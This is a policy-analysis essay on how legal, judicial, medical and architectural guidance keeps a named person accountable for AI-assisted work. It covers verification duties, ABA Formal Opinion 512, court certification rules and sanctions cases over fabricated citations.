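# Policy guidance on human accountability for AI in law, courts, medicine and architecture: what it requires and what it leaves open

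## Why four professions keep a named person answerable for AI-assisted work

Lawyers, judges, doctors and architects increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) in their work. Most of the new tools are generative, meaning they write text or make images in response to plain-language requests. A lawyer can have one draft a brief (a party's written argument to a court), and a doctor can have one write up a visit or suggest a diagnosis. Each field now has guidance on such use, which includes binding texts, such as court rules, and advisory ones, such as ethics committee opinions. Most of this guidance permits AI on the condition that a named person is accountable, meaning that they must answer for the work whoever or whatever produced it. This condition leaves open how closely the person must check the AI's output and what happens when the check fails.

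### What AI does in each field

Lawyers use AI mostly to find law and to produce documents. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys' AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports that the share of Texas lawyers using AI rose from 30% in 2024 to 62% in 2026. Legal research was the most common use, at 53%, and the general-purpose chatbot ChatGPT had about twice as many users as the most popular specialist legal product. Other surveys found higher adoption. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) drew on responses from more than 700 lawyers. LexisNexis, which sells legal AI, put adoption at 94% in *Scaling up*, a survey of 543 legal professionals in the United Kingdom. Much of the difference between surveys is probably due to who chose to answer and what counted as use. Frequency of use may be the better measure. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About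 AI* (2026) found that 47% of law firm attorneys reported using AI three or more times a week, up from 27% a year earlier.

By their own account, judges have adopted AI more slowly. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) wrote to a random sample of 502 US federal judges in December 2025 and received 112 replies. More than 60% of respondents had used an AI tool in judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was again the most common use, at 30.0%. Only 1.8% used AI to draft orders, opinions or other documents for the case file, and the same share used it to make decisions. These self-reports are somewhat unreliable, since fifteen judges who named an AI tool they used at work later ticked "I don't use AI in my work".

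There is less evidence on state courts. In spring 2025, only 17% of 443 judges and court staff said that their court used generative AI, according to LawNext's *U.S. state courts cautiously approach AI despite efficiency promises and staffing crises* (2025). That figure is surely out of date. By August 2026, the Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026) described state courts as moving past the question of whether to adopt AI at all. Thirteen interviews with state and federal judges in late 2025, which the National Center for State Courts (NCSC) describes in *Judicial use of generative AI*, show more clearly how early adopters use it. These judges kept mainly to low-risk jobs such as speeches and meeting notes, according to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*. Some had tried AI for drafting opinions, but only after deciding the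 case themselves.

Doctors use AI mostly for reading and paperwork. The American Medical Association (AMA), in its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), found that 72% of US doctors had at least one AI application in their practice. The AMA's headline figure of 81% also counts doctors who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, three times the 2024 share. About 30% used AI to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 28% used it for visit notes, charts and billing codes. Help with diagnosis was less common, at 17%, up from 12%.

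Architects first used AI to make images and have since begun using it for technical work. In the latest annual member survey by the Royal Institute of British Architects (RIBA), 74% of practices use AI at least occasionally, up from 59% in 2025 and 41% in 2024 (Croft and Benz, 2026, *RIBA AI Report 2026 charts the growing role of artificial intelligence*). Of the practices that use AI, 56% make early design images with it. Other uses matter more for safety: 40% check designs against standards and regulations with it, and 24% write specifications or do technical design. The American figures are older. In *The Architect's Journey to Specification 2024* (2025), a study by the American Institute of Architects (AIA), only 6% of the profession used AI regularly. The AIA's more recent article *Architects and AI* describes firms that use it for early concepts, building-code research, documentation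 checks and repetitive drafting.

### Why these fields license people or appoint them to office

People who depend on these professions usually cannot tell whether the work is good. A client who loses in court can seldom tell a weak brief from a weak case, and litigants cannot choose their judge. A patient who recovers might have recovered without treatment. The people who sleep in a building never see the drawings, and a badly placed exit stair does no harm until there is a fire.

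Licensing deals with this by giving the assessment to a body that can make it. The body sets the education and examinations required to practise, and it can investigate and punish practitioners afterwards. CLEAR's *Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"*, a short digest of an opinion piece from an association of licensing regulators, lists what a licence brings: education, ethical standards, continuing training, discipline, and duties to the client or patient. Judges instead take office through a public procedure of appointment or election. A higher court can reverse their decisions, and a disciplinary body can act against them for misconduct. In Britain, though, the law protects the title of architect but lets anyone design a building, and RIBA wants this to change. Its announcement, which the Construction Industry Council (CIC) carried as *AI adoption reaches tipping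 point across UK architecture* (2026), repeats its demand that people who make critical decisions about buildings have the specific competence for the task.

None of these mechanisms works on an AI system, because it has no licence to lose and no money to compensate anyone, and a disciplinary panel cannot call it to explain itself. Most or all of them could work on the company that made it, and the opinion piece in CLEAR's digest argues for requiring that company to test accuracy, disclose limitations, keep records and accept liability for foreseeable harm. These duties would make the company answerable too, but they would not obviously be a reason to release the professional, since the company never meets the client and does not know the case.

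A more awkward objection is that the named person may not have the information needed to evaluate the AI. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, studied the New York court system's AI rules and guidelines and concluded that they leave this evaluation to the people least equipped to do it. A lawyer can answer for a brief without any figures on how often the tool gets that kind of brief wrong. A self-represented litigant is in a worse position, yet the duties New York attaches to every signature on court papers also bind litigants with no licence or training. The objection seems right as far as it goes. A licence or signature identifies someone to hold to account, but the information that person needs has to come from elsewhere.

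Each profession has its own way of making a named person answerable for the work. In litigation, a lawyer signs the court filing. A judge must make the decision personally and issues the ruling under their own name. A clinician must use independent judgment before acting on software's suggestion for a patient. A licensed American architect takes responsibility for technical documents by stamping them with a seal.

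### Accountability, verification, supervision and liability

Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for a brief, then signs and files it without reading it. Every case in it happens to be real and every argument is sound. She became accountable for the brief when she signed it, even though she had verified none of it.

Verification means checking an AI output against something independent of it, such as the cited case, the patient or the building code. Reading the brief for sense would not have been enough, and neither would asking the same chatbot whether its cases exist. Some courts also require certification, a signed statement that someone has checked the filing. If the lawyer's court is one of them, she has also signed a false statement and is accountable for that too. Williams points out that certifying a filing means taking personal responsibility for it, but that even an honest certificate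 does not establish that the lawyer was right to rely on the tool. Conversely, a paralegal who looks up every case has verified the brief, but the court will not hold the paralegal accountable for it.

Supervision means directing the work of other people or of a tool by deciding who may use which system, for what, and with what checks. A supervisor may never see a particular output. Accountability can also extend beyond what a person supervises. In Jaitley and colleagues' survey of federal judges, some said they did not know whether their staff used AI at all, though they answer for every ruling that leaves their chambers.

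Legal liability is narrower than any of these. It is a duty enforceable in court to pay compensation or bear a penalty. A negligence claim generally requires that the work fell below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent member of the profession would have done, and that this caused harm. The lawyer with the lucky brief was careless, but she therefore owes her client no damages. Someone other than the accountable person can also be liable, as when a hospital pays for the mistake of a doctor it employs. American judges are generally immune from claims for damages over their rulings, even though they are accountable for them. Doctors seem to care about the difference between accountability and liability. When the AMA asked them to rank seven regulatory steps that would increase their trust in AI, 31% put clear liability frameworks first, more than chose any other step.

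In a well-run law office, the partner who signs a document has usually also set the rules for the juniors, looked up the cases and carried the insurance. People probably confuse these four roles because the same person tends to fill them all. AI makes it easy to sign work that nobody has checked, because a finished-looking document can now reach the signer without any human having worked through its sources. A rule that the professional "remains responsible" then establishes who is accountable, but it may not settle anything else.

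### What happens to someone who ignores the guidance

The force of a text depends on who issued it. A statute, passed by a legislature, binds everyone it covers, and penalties for breaking it range from a fine to the loss of a licence or, in some cases, prosecution. A court rule binds those who appear before the court. If a filing breaks the rule, a judge can reject it, fine the person who signed it, make that person pay the other side's costs, or refer a lawyer to the disciplinary authorities. Rules of professional conduct bind lawyers in states that have adopted them, and a serious breach can end a lawyer's career.

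An ethics opinion is a committee's interpretation of the conduct rules and has less authority than the rules themselves. The best known on AI is the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024. Lawyers do not lose their licences merely for disregarding the opinion, but the same behaviour may breach the underlying rule, and a disciplinary panel may well interpret that rule as the committee did.

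Institutional policies bind the staff of a particular hospital, firm or court system, and the employer usually enforces them through a reprimand, withdrawal of access to the tool, or dismissal. Many institutions have no such policy. Croft and Benz report that 19% of British architecture practices have a documented policy, and about a quarter of the federal judges in the survey had no official policy for their chambers. LawNext's *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (2026) reports a survey of more than 1,300 legal professionals by the software company 8am, which found that most law firms lacked either a formal AI policy or a training programme. Even where a policy exists, staff may not follow it. Williams cites *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a lawyer filed invented material although the firm's written policy required independent verification of AI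 output. The lawyer had to attend training courses on AI tools.

Position statements, in which a professional association sets out its view, have the least force. The American Institute of Architects issued one on AI in January 2026. Ignoring a position statement carries no direct penalty, but a claimant in a negligence case can offer it as evidence of what competent members of the profession do.

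A document's title doesn't reliably show how binding it is. New York's court rule on AI in filings took effect in June 2026, but its review duties are part of a model rule that applies only where a judge has chosen to adopt it.

### The errors that a check has to find

The best-known AI error in law is the fabricated citation, a reference to a case, statute or quotation that does not exist. One federal judge told Jaitley and colleagues about a law clerk who had finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. The AI tool's memo cited 11 cases, and 10 of them were fake.

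Fabricated citations are errors of commission, meaning that something wrong appears in the output, where a reader can check it. Another example is a real case with a misstated holding (the point the court decided). AI products with access to a legal database can reduce the number of invented cases, as Jaitley and colleagues note, but it is harder to stop them from summarising a real case wrongly. In a medical note, the equivalent would be a record of an examination that never took place. In a set of drawings, it might be a corridor narrower than the building code allows.

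An error of omission leaves out something that should be in the output. Williams's examples are a material fact and a controlling authority, meaning a decision that the court must follow. One New York judge considers missing controlling authority a major problem in AI-generated filings, which tend to omit binding decisions of the state's own appellate courts. In medicine, the software might omit from the note an allergy that the patient mentioned. Even a careful reading of the draft may not reveal the omission, because nothing in the draft shows that anything is missing. An architect who checks an AI-written code study against the sections it cites will catch a wrong corridor width but miss a fire-safety requirement that the study omits, unless she already knows that it applies.

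## Lawyers: how much checking the conduct rules demand

American lawyers have no single binding rule on how thoroughly to check AI output. The most influential text is Formal Opinion 512, an advisory opinion that the ethics committee of the American Bar Association (ABA) issued in July 2024. It interprets the ABA's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, on which the states base their own conduct rules.

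### What Formal Opinion 512 asks of the lawyer

The committee began with Model Rule 1.1, on competence. A lawyer who uses a generative tool needs a reasonable understanding of what it can and cannot do. The lawyer doesn't have to be an expert. Muchman (2024), a member of the committee, explains that lawyers can usually become competent by studying the subject themselves or consulting someone who knows it. They need this understanding before they check the tool's output, because a lawyer who doesn't know that chatbots invent cases has no particular reason to check whether a case exists.

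A lawyer who relies on an AI tool's output without an "appropriate degree of independent verification or review" may breach the duty of competence in Rule 1.1. The committee did not set that degree, because it depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer collecting ideas for a negotiation can check less than one advising a client on whether it can cancel a contract. However much she checks, the lawyer remains fully responsible to the client for the work. If she checks as much as a careful colleague would and an error still gets through, she is accountable for it but has probably not breached the rule.

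The most disputed passage allows less verification when a tool is made specifically for legal work, particularly if the lawyer's past experience with it makes relying on it reasonable. The Mississippi Bar copied this passage verbatim into its Opinion 267, and an article in the National Law Review calls it wrong in both places. The facts of *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a federal case in Mississippi, support this criticism. One lawyer had used an AI program for drafting legal documents for about six months, including in other cases, but told the judge she had not known AI could invent cases. The judge did not believe her, but if she was telling the truth, she had used the program for six months without learning this. Experience with a tool is a reason to trust it only if the lawyer has been checking its output. Her opponent used software built for legal research, which produced four citations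 that nobody could match to a published decision.

### The contract example

The committee gave one example of lighter checking. A lawyer who wants a tool to summarise many long contracts first reads a smaller subset herself and compares them with the tool's summaries. If the summaries are accurate, she does not necessarily have to read the remaining contracts.

This test also lets the lawyer catch omissions, such as a clause missing from the summary, because she reads each test contract in full.

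The committee gave no sample size, which weakens the inference from the tested subset to the rest. Suppose the tool gets one summary in ten wrong. A random test of 20 contracts would find no errors about 12% of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times), and the lawyer would then accept roughly 50 faulty summaries in the next 500. Testing 50 contracts cuts the chance of finding no errors to about 0.5%. But a tool that gets only one summary in a hundred wrong would still pass the 50-contract test about 60% of the time. These figures assume that the lawyer picks the test contracts at random. If she picks the short ones, she learns less about how the tool handles the long ones.

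The committee did not set an acceptable error rate either. Its example covers only the case where the summaries are accurate. If two of the 50 are wrong, the lawyer could read everything, change her instructions to the tool and test again, or accept the errors. The right choice presumably depends on the stakes. Missing one clause that lets the main supplier end its contract when the client sells its business could matter more than getting 40 dates wrong.

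The example also doesn't address how tools change over time. Vendors update their models, so a test from March may be a poor guide to the version the lawyer is using in June. The same problem arises if she tests the tool on leases and then uses it on loan agreements. The committee advised lawyers to keep up with how the tools develop, which suggests retesting, but it didn't specify when or how often.

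The committee could hardly have chosen numbers in 2024 that would suit every tool and task, and it expected to have to update its guidance. For now, lawyers who want to follow its example have to choose the numbers themselves. They can still learn from such a test how often the tool gets this sort of work wrong, which is some of the information that Williams found missing from New York's rules.

### Stricter and looser guidance elsewhere

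California is moving towards a stricter standard. In August 2025 the state's Supreme Court directed the State Bar to consider adding its AI guidance to the comments on the conduct rules, and asked it to address agentic tools, which plan and carry out a series of steps with little or no human involvement. The bar's ethics committee responded by proposing a new comment on competence that would require a lawyer to independently review and verify "any output" of the technology that she uses in representing a client, according to the ABA Journal's *California bar proposes first AI-specific changes to ethics rules*.

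Taken literally, those words rule out the ABA's contract example, in which the lawyer relies on hundreds of summaries that nobody has compared with the contracts. A lawyer could reply that testing a sample verifies the whole batch, and the proposed wording doesn't clearly settle whether it does. *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*, an article in the Daily Journal, objects that, on a strict reading, lawyers could hardly comply without giving up the efficiency that makes agentic tools worth using. As of May 2026, the comment was still a proposal that the State Bar's board had yet to consider.

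The bar also drafted new advisory guidance, which Mohebbi and Brewer (2026) submitted to the board that month in *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance*. It makes lawyers responsible for reviewing and approving all outputs, decisions, advice and filings, and it calls for more oversight as a system becomes more autonomous. The drafters were concerned about fabricated citations, but they also wanted the lawyer, not the software, to keep control of strategy. This seems right, because an agentic tool may select which issues to research, and checking its memo will not reveal the ones it dropped.

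New York's professional bodies have been less prescriptive. The New York City Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 2024-5 a little over a week after the ABA's opinion. According to The Daily Record (2024), its committee set out general advice in a chart and said that lawyers in a developing area need "guardrails" rather than hard restrictions. Warren (2025), in *When Ethics Opinions Play Catch-Up*, thought the opinion was careful but perhaps left too much ambiguous, and wanted guidance that lawyers could act on.

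The New York State Bar Association's guidelines of January 2026 are more concrete, but they address only organisations that provide civil legal services, such as legal aid offices. They recommend starting with internal tasks such as research and drafting, leaving client-facing tools until later, and training staff to evaluate AI as well as use it (Melnitsky, 2026, *New Guidelines for Using AI To Aid Civil Legal Service Organizations*). An organisation that follows this advice limits the harm an error can do, but it still has to decide how closely to check each piece of research.

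In England, the Bar Council, which represents barristers, updated its AI guidance in November 2025. Gan's *The AI Accountability Reckoning* reports that the guidance describes verifying citations and legal propositions as mandatory. It warns that barristers who skip this step risk discipline and orders to pay the costs they have wasted. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, also tells its members to review and verify what AI produces, and provides checklists aimed particularly at small firms and in-house teams. Both bodies drew on *Ayinde*, in which the High Court held lawyers responsible for fictitious authorities whether or not an AI tool had produced them. The Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe (CCBE), an association of national bars, published a non-binding guide in October 2025 that also asks lawyers to check AI output before using it.

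Much of the disagreement between these texts is about work that never reaches a court. The rules on signing court papers would forbid a lawyer from reading only a sample of the cases in a brief before filing it, and nobody suggests otherwise. In a contract review, where no judge or opponent is looking for mistakes, the ABA's standard permits sampling, while California's proposed comment may not.

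### Supervising people who use AI, and the AI itself

AI-assisted work often reaches the responsible lawyer through somebody else. Model Rule 5.1 requires a firm's partners and managers to make reasonable efforts to put measures in place so that its lawyers follow the conduct rules. A lawyer who directly supervises another lawyer must also make reasonable efforts to ensure that lawyer complies. Rule 5.3 creates similar duties towards people who are not lawyers, such as paralegals and outside contractors. Under these rules, a supervisor is not automatically responsible for a subordinate's breach, but she is responsible if she ordered it, knowingly approved it, or learned of it in time to limit the damage and did nothing.

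Formal Opinion 512 applies these duties to AI. Managers must set clear policies on permitted uses, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that lawyers and other staff meet their professional obligations when using the tools. Muchman adds that firms should train people in the tools and the ethical issues they raise. The committee drew on its earlier opinions on outsourcing for how firms should deal with AI vendors. For example, a firm should check a vendor's references and credentials and make sure it would have a legal remedy if the vendor broke the agreement.

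The comparison with outsourcing works better for assessing the vendor than for checking the tool's output. A supervisor can ask a contract lawyer how she reached a conclusion, and can learn over several months which of her memos need closer checking. An AI tool's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, and the tool may change with the next update.

California's drafters instead based the duty to supervise AI on competence. Mohebbi and Brewer's document states that a competent lawyer must supervise "technological agents". It uses "supervise" in its ordinary sense, not as a reference to the rules on subordinates. Rules 5.1 and 5.3 require reasonable efforts from people in charge, but every lawyer owes the client competence, so the duty to supervise AI also covers lawyers who manage nobody.

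English law has addressed delegation in a case about a human employee, *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys*. A senior employee of a law firm, who was not an authorised solicitor, had carried out substantial parts of a lawsuit. Conducting litigation is a reserved activity under the Legal Services Act 2007, so only certain people may do it. The High Court held that supervision by a solicitor did not make the arrangement lawful. The Court of Appeal was less strict, holding that an unauthorised person may perform such tasks on behalf of an authorised person, who must remain responsible for them and put in place proper arrangements for delegation, direction, management, supervision and control.

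Akber Datoo, who co-chairs the Law Society's technology and law committee, discussed what the judgment means for AI in the *Law Gazette*. The court did not decide when software stops being the solicitor's tool and starts, in substance, to conduct the litigation. One of Datoo's test cases is a system that chooses the next procedural step, writes the pleading and triggers its filing, with only nominal review by the solicitor on the file. He suggests that such a solicitor may be little more than a fuse, which absorbs the failure without directing the current. This extends the judgment by analogy, but the analogy seems fair, since a solicitor who needs real control over a trained colleague's work would seem to need at least as much over a machine's.

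The Court of Appeal left the details of proper supervision to the regulators. According to Datoo, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, has responded by reviewing its guidance and has said it will make updates where necessary. He would like the guidance to include worked examples of how much review AI-generated work needs, when a solicitor should sign it off and what records to keep. The ABA left much the same details open.

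### Whether a firm's policy is enough

Two American decisions test the value of a written policy. In the first, the large law firm Butler Snow was defending a former head of Alabama's prison system against a prisoner's lawsuit. In May 2025 it filed two motions containing five bad citations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Sanctions Order* (2025) describes in unusual detail how this happened. One lawyer drafted the motions and sent them to his supervising partners. A partner added citations from ChatGPT without looking any of them up. The drafter checked the additions for grammar and typos but not for accuracy, because he did not normally check citations from his superiors. The partner who led the practice group skimmed one motion, focusing on the facts and headings, and never reviewed the other.

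Rule 5.1 mainly deals with supervisors catching the mistakes of people below them. Here a supervisor made the mistake, and the person below him did not think it was his job to catch it. Butler Snow later told the court that it needed to make clear to junior lawyers that they must verify whatever they sign, even if a senior colleague sent it.

The firm already had rules against what the partner did. In June 2023 it had warned all its lawyers that AI output could look well researched and be wholly inaccurate. From then on, lawyers who wanted to use such tools for research needed written permission from a practice group leader and had to do a full check by traditional methods. Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the licensing authorities. She did not sanction the firm, because it had made reasonable efforts to prevent the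 misconduct and had responded seriously once it was discovered. Its response included paying another firm to check more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings, which found no further fabrications.

Gan takes the case as evidence that good governance protects a firm. It protected Butler Snow partly because of a gap in the rules. Under Rule 11, the federal rule on signed court papers, a firm shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. The rule does not cover motions about discovery, the stage at which the parties exchange evidence. Both motions in this case were about discovery, so Judge Manasco had to use the court's inherent power to punish abuse, which requires bad faith or its equivalent. Butler Snow had warned its lawyers for two years and had plainly not acted in bad faith. She did not have to decide whether its policies would also have counted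 as exceptional circumstances under Rule 11. The firm itself had asked only that any sanction on it be modest.

In *Withers*, a lawyer was suing the city of Aberdeen, Mississippi, over legal fees, and both sides filed briefs with fabricated citations. The city's lead lawyer, a partner in a Texas firm, had ignored her firm's verification policy. In the June 2026 *Sanctions Order* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, Judge Sharion Aycock found it "particularly egregious" that a partner had disregarded the policy, and counted this towards a finding of bad faith.

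The judge fined the partner $3,500 and the opposing lawyer, a sole practitioner with no AI policy, $2,500. Having a policy was probably not the only reason the partner's fine was higher, since the judge also found that she had knowingly used software not designed for Mississippi law and had tried to minimise her conduct. Both lawyers lost their permission to appear in the case and may not take on another case in that court for two years. Only the sole practitioner had to attend a course on AI, because the partner had already attended several that covered it.

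Each side also had a local Mississippi lawyer whose signature was on the briefs but who had not checked them. One worked at a firm with an AI policy and the other at a two-lawyer firm without one. Judge Aycock fined each $1,000 and removed both from the case. She did not discuss whether any of the firms should share the penalties, although Rule 11 did apply this time. So neither decision establishes that a policy is enough to protect a firm under that rule.

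A good policy can do much to meet the managers' duty under Rule 5.1 to make reasonable efforts. It does not meet the duty of the lawyer who does the work, and if she ignores the policy, a judge may treat its warning as a reason for a harsher penalty. In both cases, the points of law in the briefs were said to be correct, but that did not help the lawyers. Judge Manasco called their correctness "a stroke of pure luck", and Judge Aycock quoted her with approval.

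A firm whose policy stops a fabricated citation never appears in a sanctions order, so two failures don't show that such policies don't work. But both policies relied on the lawyer who used the AI to check its output, and neither firm seems to have had a way of noticing when that lawyer didn't. Butler Snow has since promised to review all legal authority in every document before filing, to confirm that each citation exists, is accurate and is relevant. If someone other than the author does that review, one lawyer's lapse will no longer be enough to put an invented case in front of a judge.

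## Court filings: the signature as proof of checking

A lawyer who signs a filing for an American federal trial court certifies that she has looked into its claims. This duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a binding rule much older than generative AI. Most of the AI rules that courts have issued since 2023 restate this duty or add to it.

### What a signature certifies

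Rule 11 requires a lawyer, or a party who has no lawyer, to sign every written motion and similar paper. The signer certifies that the paper has no improper purpose, such as delay, and that its factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will. The signer also certifies that the paper's legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. Fabricated citations usually breach this last requirement.

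The certification covers the signer's "knowledge, information, and belief, formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", so it does not guarantee that the filing is correct. A lawyer who reads a case and misunderstands a hard passage has probably complied, but one who never opened the case has not, even if she sincerely believed that it existed. A judge who suspects a violation can order the signer to explain why she should not be sanctioned (to "show cause").

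*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) was the first widely known case to apply the rule to AI. A passenger was suing an airline over an injury in federal court in New York. One of his lawyers did the research with ChatGPT, and a colleague signed the brief without reading the cases it cited. The airline could not find several of them, and when the judge asked for copies, the lawyers submitted opinions that ChatGPT had also made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He found bad faith partly because the lawyers kept defending the cases after the airline had questioned them. He also held that a fake opinion is not "existing law", and judges still rely on this holding, as in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026).

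English lawyers make no such certification about the law when they sign a document. In *Ayinde*, decided together with a second case in June 2025, the High Court relied instead on every lawyer's duty not to mislead the court. In the first case, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a claim against a London council. In the second, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The client had done the research himself using AI, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. The court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, whether they did the research themselves or are relying on someone else's. It referred both lawyers to their regulators and warned that serious cases could lead to contempt proceedings or a referral to the police.

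### Disclosure, certification or neither

American courts that have written AI rules since *Mata* require different things from filers. Some require them to disclose that they used AI. The Northern District of Texas, a federal trial court, requires this disclosure on "the first page under the heading 'Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence'" (Yeary, 2026), and the judge may then ask which parts the AI prepared. A judge who reads the disclosure knows to check the citations more carefully, but doesn't know whether the lawyer has checked them.

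Other judges also require a certificate. Chief Judge Scott Palk's *Disclosure and Certification Requirements*, in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma, require filers to name the specific tool and certify that they have checked everything it drafted. The *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*, issued by a single judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, requires a certificate signed by everyone who helped draft the filing.

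The US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit, which covers Colorado, Oklahoma and four other states, posted a certification rule on November 20, 2026. Lawyers and self-represented parties who use AI must certify that a human has verified all cited authorities and quotations, according to *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026). From the start of 2027, the court can respond to a violation by treating the affected issue as waived, striking the document, affirming the decision under appeal or dismissing the appeal. It can also impose a fine or make the filer pay some of the opponent's legal fees. The certification in the draft released for comment in September also covered legal analysis, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters story.

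Waiver and dismissal mostly hurt the client. Rule 11 does not let a judge fine a represented client for a bad legal argument, because the lawyer is responsible for the legal arguments. If the client loses an issue on appeal because the lawyer cited an invented case, the client may have to sue the lawyer to recover anything.

Everyone who signs a court filing in Florida now represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", whether or not AI was used to prepare it. The Supreme Court of Florida (2026) added this line to Rule 2.515, the statewide rule on signatures, in May 2026. It replaced orders from several of the state's judicial circuits, which had each set their own requirements for disclosing AI use and certifying accuracy. Florida requires neither disclosure nor a separate certificate, and local courts may not add such requirements, though they may still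 warn people about AI.

On its face, Florida's line is stricter than Rule 11. The signer vouches for the "good grounds" of her document only to the best of her knowledge, information and belief, but she vouches for the authorities without that qualification. A lawyer who checks carefully and still misses a fake citation has therefore made a false representation. Whether she is punished is up to the judge, who may impose no sanction or anything from a reprimand to contempt or dismissal.

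The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) created Part 161, which sets a policy that filers should not have to disclose AI use, since their duties are the same however they produce a paper. Judges may still write their own AI rules, though the order encourages them to adopt its model rule. The model rule requires anyone who used AI to "carefully review the paper and independently ensure" that none of its cases, statutes or "other material" is made up. Under that rule, the signature certifies both that the review took place and that the paper contains nothing invented. An opponent can look up the cases to check that they exist, but only the signer and her colleagues are likely to know whether the review took place.

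Unlike the New York rule, Connecticut's also applies to evidence. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that the state's judges now require filers to independently verify AI-generated evidence as well as citations, and threaten sanctions that could end a case.

Oklahoma has the kind of patchwork of rules that Florida's Supreme Court wanted to avoid. A lawyer there may have to tell one federal judge which AI tool she used and certify her citations to the Tenth Circuit. Under the Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *Rule 1.17 Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, she must also ensure that "a person responsible for the document" has verified any text the AI produced or modified. In November 2026, two counties introduced their own verification rules, according to The Oklahoma City Focal's *Oklahoma and Canadian County Courts Impose New AI Verification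 Rules* (2026).

### The case against special rules

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered a rule on generative AI in November 2023 and dropped it the next year. The proposal, as quoted on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, would have required filers to certify either that they had not used generative AI in drafting or that all generated text had been "reviewed for accuracy and approved by a human". The UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* reports that many of the lawyers who commented thought the rule unnecessary, since they already had to check what they filed.

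An article in the Texas Lawbook added that the certificate could invite satellite litigation, meaning side disputes about the certificate rather than the case. For example, if a lawyer finds a real case using a research database with AI features and then writes the brief herself, the parties could argue about whether she used AI "in drafting" it.

Some lawyers may not realise that they have used AI. In November 2026 two senior High Court judges in England criticised a crown prosecutor who had cited an imaginary case. The Guardian, quoted in guestposter's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), understood that the case came from an AI response generated during an internet search. Other lawyers deny using AI at all. In *State v. Smith* (Nebraska Supreme Court, December 2026), a lawyer admitted that two citations in her brief were fictitious but said that nobody had used generative AI to write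 that section. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) reports that the court struck the citations and the related arguments and referred her for possible discipline, without having to decide where the citations came from. Under a rule that applied only to AI-assisted filings, the main dispute could have been whether anyone had used AI.

It is harder to tell whether special rules prevent fabricated citations. The National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) argues that the present mixture of rules has done little, and calls for a nationwide rule that deters more strongly. In *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma, lawyers breached Rule 11 and the judge's existing guidelines requiring disclosure and certification. But case reports don't record when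 such rules, or law firms' AI policies, succeed. Comparing filings from before and after a court adopts a rule would give better evidence.

The Tenth Circuit's clerk, Chris Wolpert, conceded to Reuters that lawyers must already check their filings, but said the court was acting because some still weren't doing it. A certificate at least reminds people of the duty when they sign, which could matter most to those who have never heard of Rule 11. Florida's single line does much the same without requiring anyone to decide what counts as AI, so it seems the better design. The Fifth Circuit's critics could still call it redundant, but they would have much less to litigate.

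### Who has to do the checking

In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal court held that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible attorney "has not personally read and verified" (quoted in the Daily Journal's *Your new co-counsel*). The lawyer in that case had to pay $10,000, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. A bill that ComplexDiscovery described in August 2026 would add a similar duty to the state's code of civil procedure, though it requires only that the attorney has "personally verified" the citation.

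In July 2026, the judges in *Del Biaggio v. Bansen* considered whether a lawyer can leave the checking to a paralegal. During recesses in another trial, a lawyer had used AI to add passages to an appeal brief. He asked his paralegal to verify the new quotations, but she thought he had already done so, and nobody checked them. He blamed a communication error. The judges replied that his plan would have been inappropriate even if it had worked, because he had never intended to read the cases himself. In the extracts that Reason published, they also say he should have been suspicious because the AI supplied quotations making exactly the point he needed, one supposedly from the California Supreme Court, when he had found nothing of the kind in his own earlier research on the issue.

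He had to pay $1,500. *Appeal Sanctions, Paralegal Time, Reasonableness Of Fees* (California Attorney's Fees, 2026) notes that the same opinion allowed a party to recover the cost of paralegals' work under a contract that provided for attorney's fees. So in California a paralegal's time can count toward attorney's fees, but an attorney cannot rely on a paralegal's check in place of his own.

The distinction makes sense because a paralegal can confirm that a case exists and that a quotation matches, but deciding whether the case supports the argument is legal work. A second reviewer is still valuable, and the ruling does not discourage using one. Other courts' rules are looser. The Colorado standing order accepts review by "the filer or another human", which seems to include a paralegal. A lawyer who relied on a paralegal's review would still have to satisfy Rule 11, and the Delaware Court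 of Chancery has held under its own version of that rule that lawyers cannot delegate the duty to make a reasonable inquiry.

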